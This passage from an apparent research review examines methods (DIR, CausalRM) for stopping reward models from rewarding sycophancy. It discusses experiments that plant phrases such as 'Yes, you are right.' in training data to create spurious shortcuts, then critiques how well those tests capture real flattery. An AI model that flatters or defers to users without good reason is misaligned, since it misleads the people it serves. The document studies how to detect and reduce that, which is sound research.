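All of Ng and colleagues' labels reward agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. Their experiment therefore tests whether a judge can stop relying on the phrase, but it can't reproduce a drop in score caused by labels that reward flattery.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* tested its debiasing method, DIR, by adding the same phrase to part of the training data, mostly to winners in some runs and mostly to losers in others. It then measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added only to the loser. The table covers the runs with 80% of the training data altered.

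| Share of phrases in training winners | Ordinary: clean → phrase on loser | DIR: clean → phrase on loser |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 88.0% → 92.2% |

When the phrase appeared more often in winning responses during training, DIR removed most of its effect. But any judge that penalises the phrase scores higher on this test. In the last row, the ordinary model was trained on data where the phrase appeared mostly in losing responses. Its accuracy rose by 8.4 points when the phrase marked the losing response, although it hadn't become better at judging content.

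The middle row is a more worrying result for DIR. The phrase was equally common in winners and losers, so there was no bias to correct, yet DIR's accuracy rose by 4.1 points when the phrase was added to the loser. A judge unaffected by the phrase would score the same on both versions. DIR seems to have learned a mild penalty for the phrase, though the rise comes from a single set of runs and could have another cause. A second test that adds the phrase only to the winner would settle this, because a penalty would then lower accuracy.

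*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which also splits the internal representation in two and uses one part for the score. A second output predicts preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Unlike CARD and DIR, CausalRM doesn't require anyone to identify which responses are sycophantic, which helps when raters disagree about that.

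Its test used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:". The researchers first trained the underlying language model to use the phrase, then added it to 80% of winners and 20% of losers in the reward model's training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both winners and losers. An ordinary reward model had 59.2% accuracy on Anthropic's test data, 11.4 points lower than one trained on unaltered data. CausalRM's accuracy dropped only 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

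Equal rates make this a fairer test than DIR's, because penalizing the phrase lowers accuracy as much as rewarding it. They also make it possible to check why accuracy dropped. If the phrase was added independently to each response, only one response had it in 42% of test pairs, and in half of those it was the preferred response. Even a judge that always chose the response with the phrase would score 50% on these pairs. With 70.6% accuracy on the other pairs, it would lose 8.7 points overall. The ordinary model lost 11.4, so it had probably also become worse at judging content. This is plausible because when a shortcut predicts most training labels, training does less to teach the model about content.

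### From a phrase to real agreement

Success on these tests shows that a method can make a judge ignore a known phrase, but real sycophancy is more varied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' categories include leaving out a relevant concern, hedging in a way that implies agreement, and deferring to the user without good reason. A judge could ignore "Yes, you are right." and still prefer a response that gives advice based on a false premise.

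The added phrase may not express agreement. "Sure, here is the response:" signals willingness to help, and even "Yes, you are right." makes little sense when the user has only asked for a poem. A judge can ignore such phrases without losing any information. But real agreement is informative whenever the user might be right, and a method that suppresses it can teach the judge to favor responses that contradict the user.

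The artificial correlations are also much stronger than the natural ones. When the phrase is inserted independently into each response at CausalRM's training rates, the labelled winner has it in 94% of the pairs where only one response does. In the human preference data, the winner was the more agreeable response in 53% to 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. A method that removes a strong, obvious signal may miss a weak one spread over many kinds of wording, and testing with a fixed phrase doesn't show how much accuracy would change on natural data.

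A better test would use responses that agree or disagree in ordinary language, with no phrase in common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' SycoDrift dataset contains 3,298 prompts written to invite agreement, each annotated for the validity of its claim. It doesn't include response pairs, so the tester would have to write or generate them. Its validity labels cover invalid, contested and unverifiable claims but not correct ones, so a judge that had learned to contradict users could do well on it. The tester would need to add a similar number of prompts in which the user is right, such as Ng and colleagues' questions with a correct suggestion.
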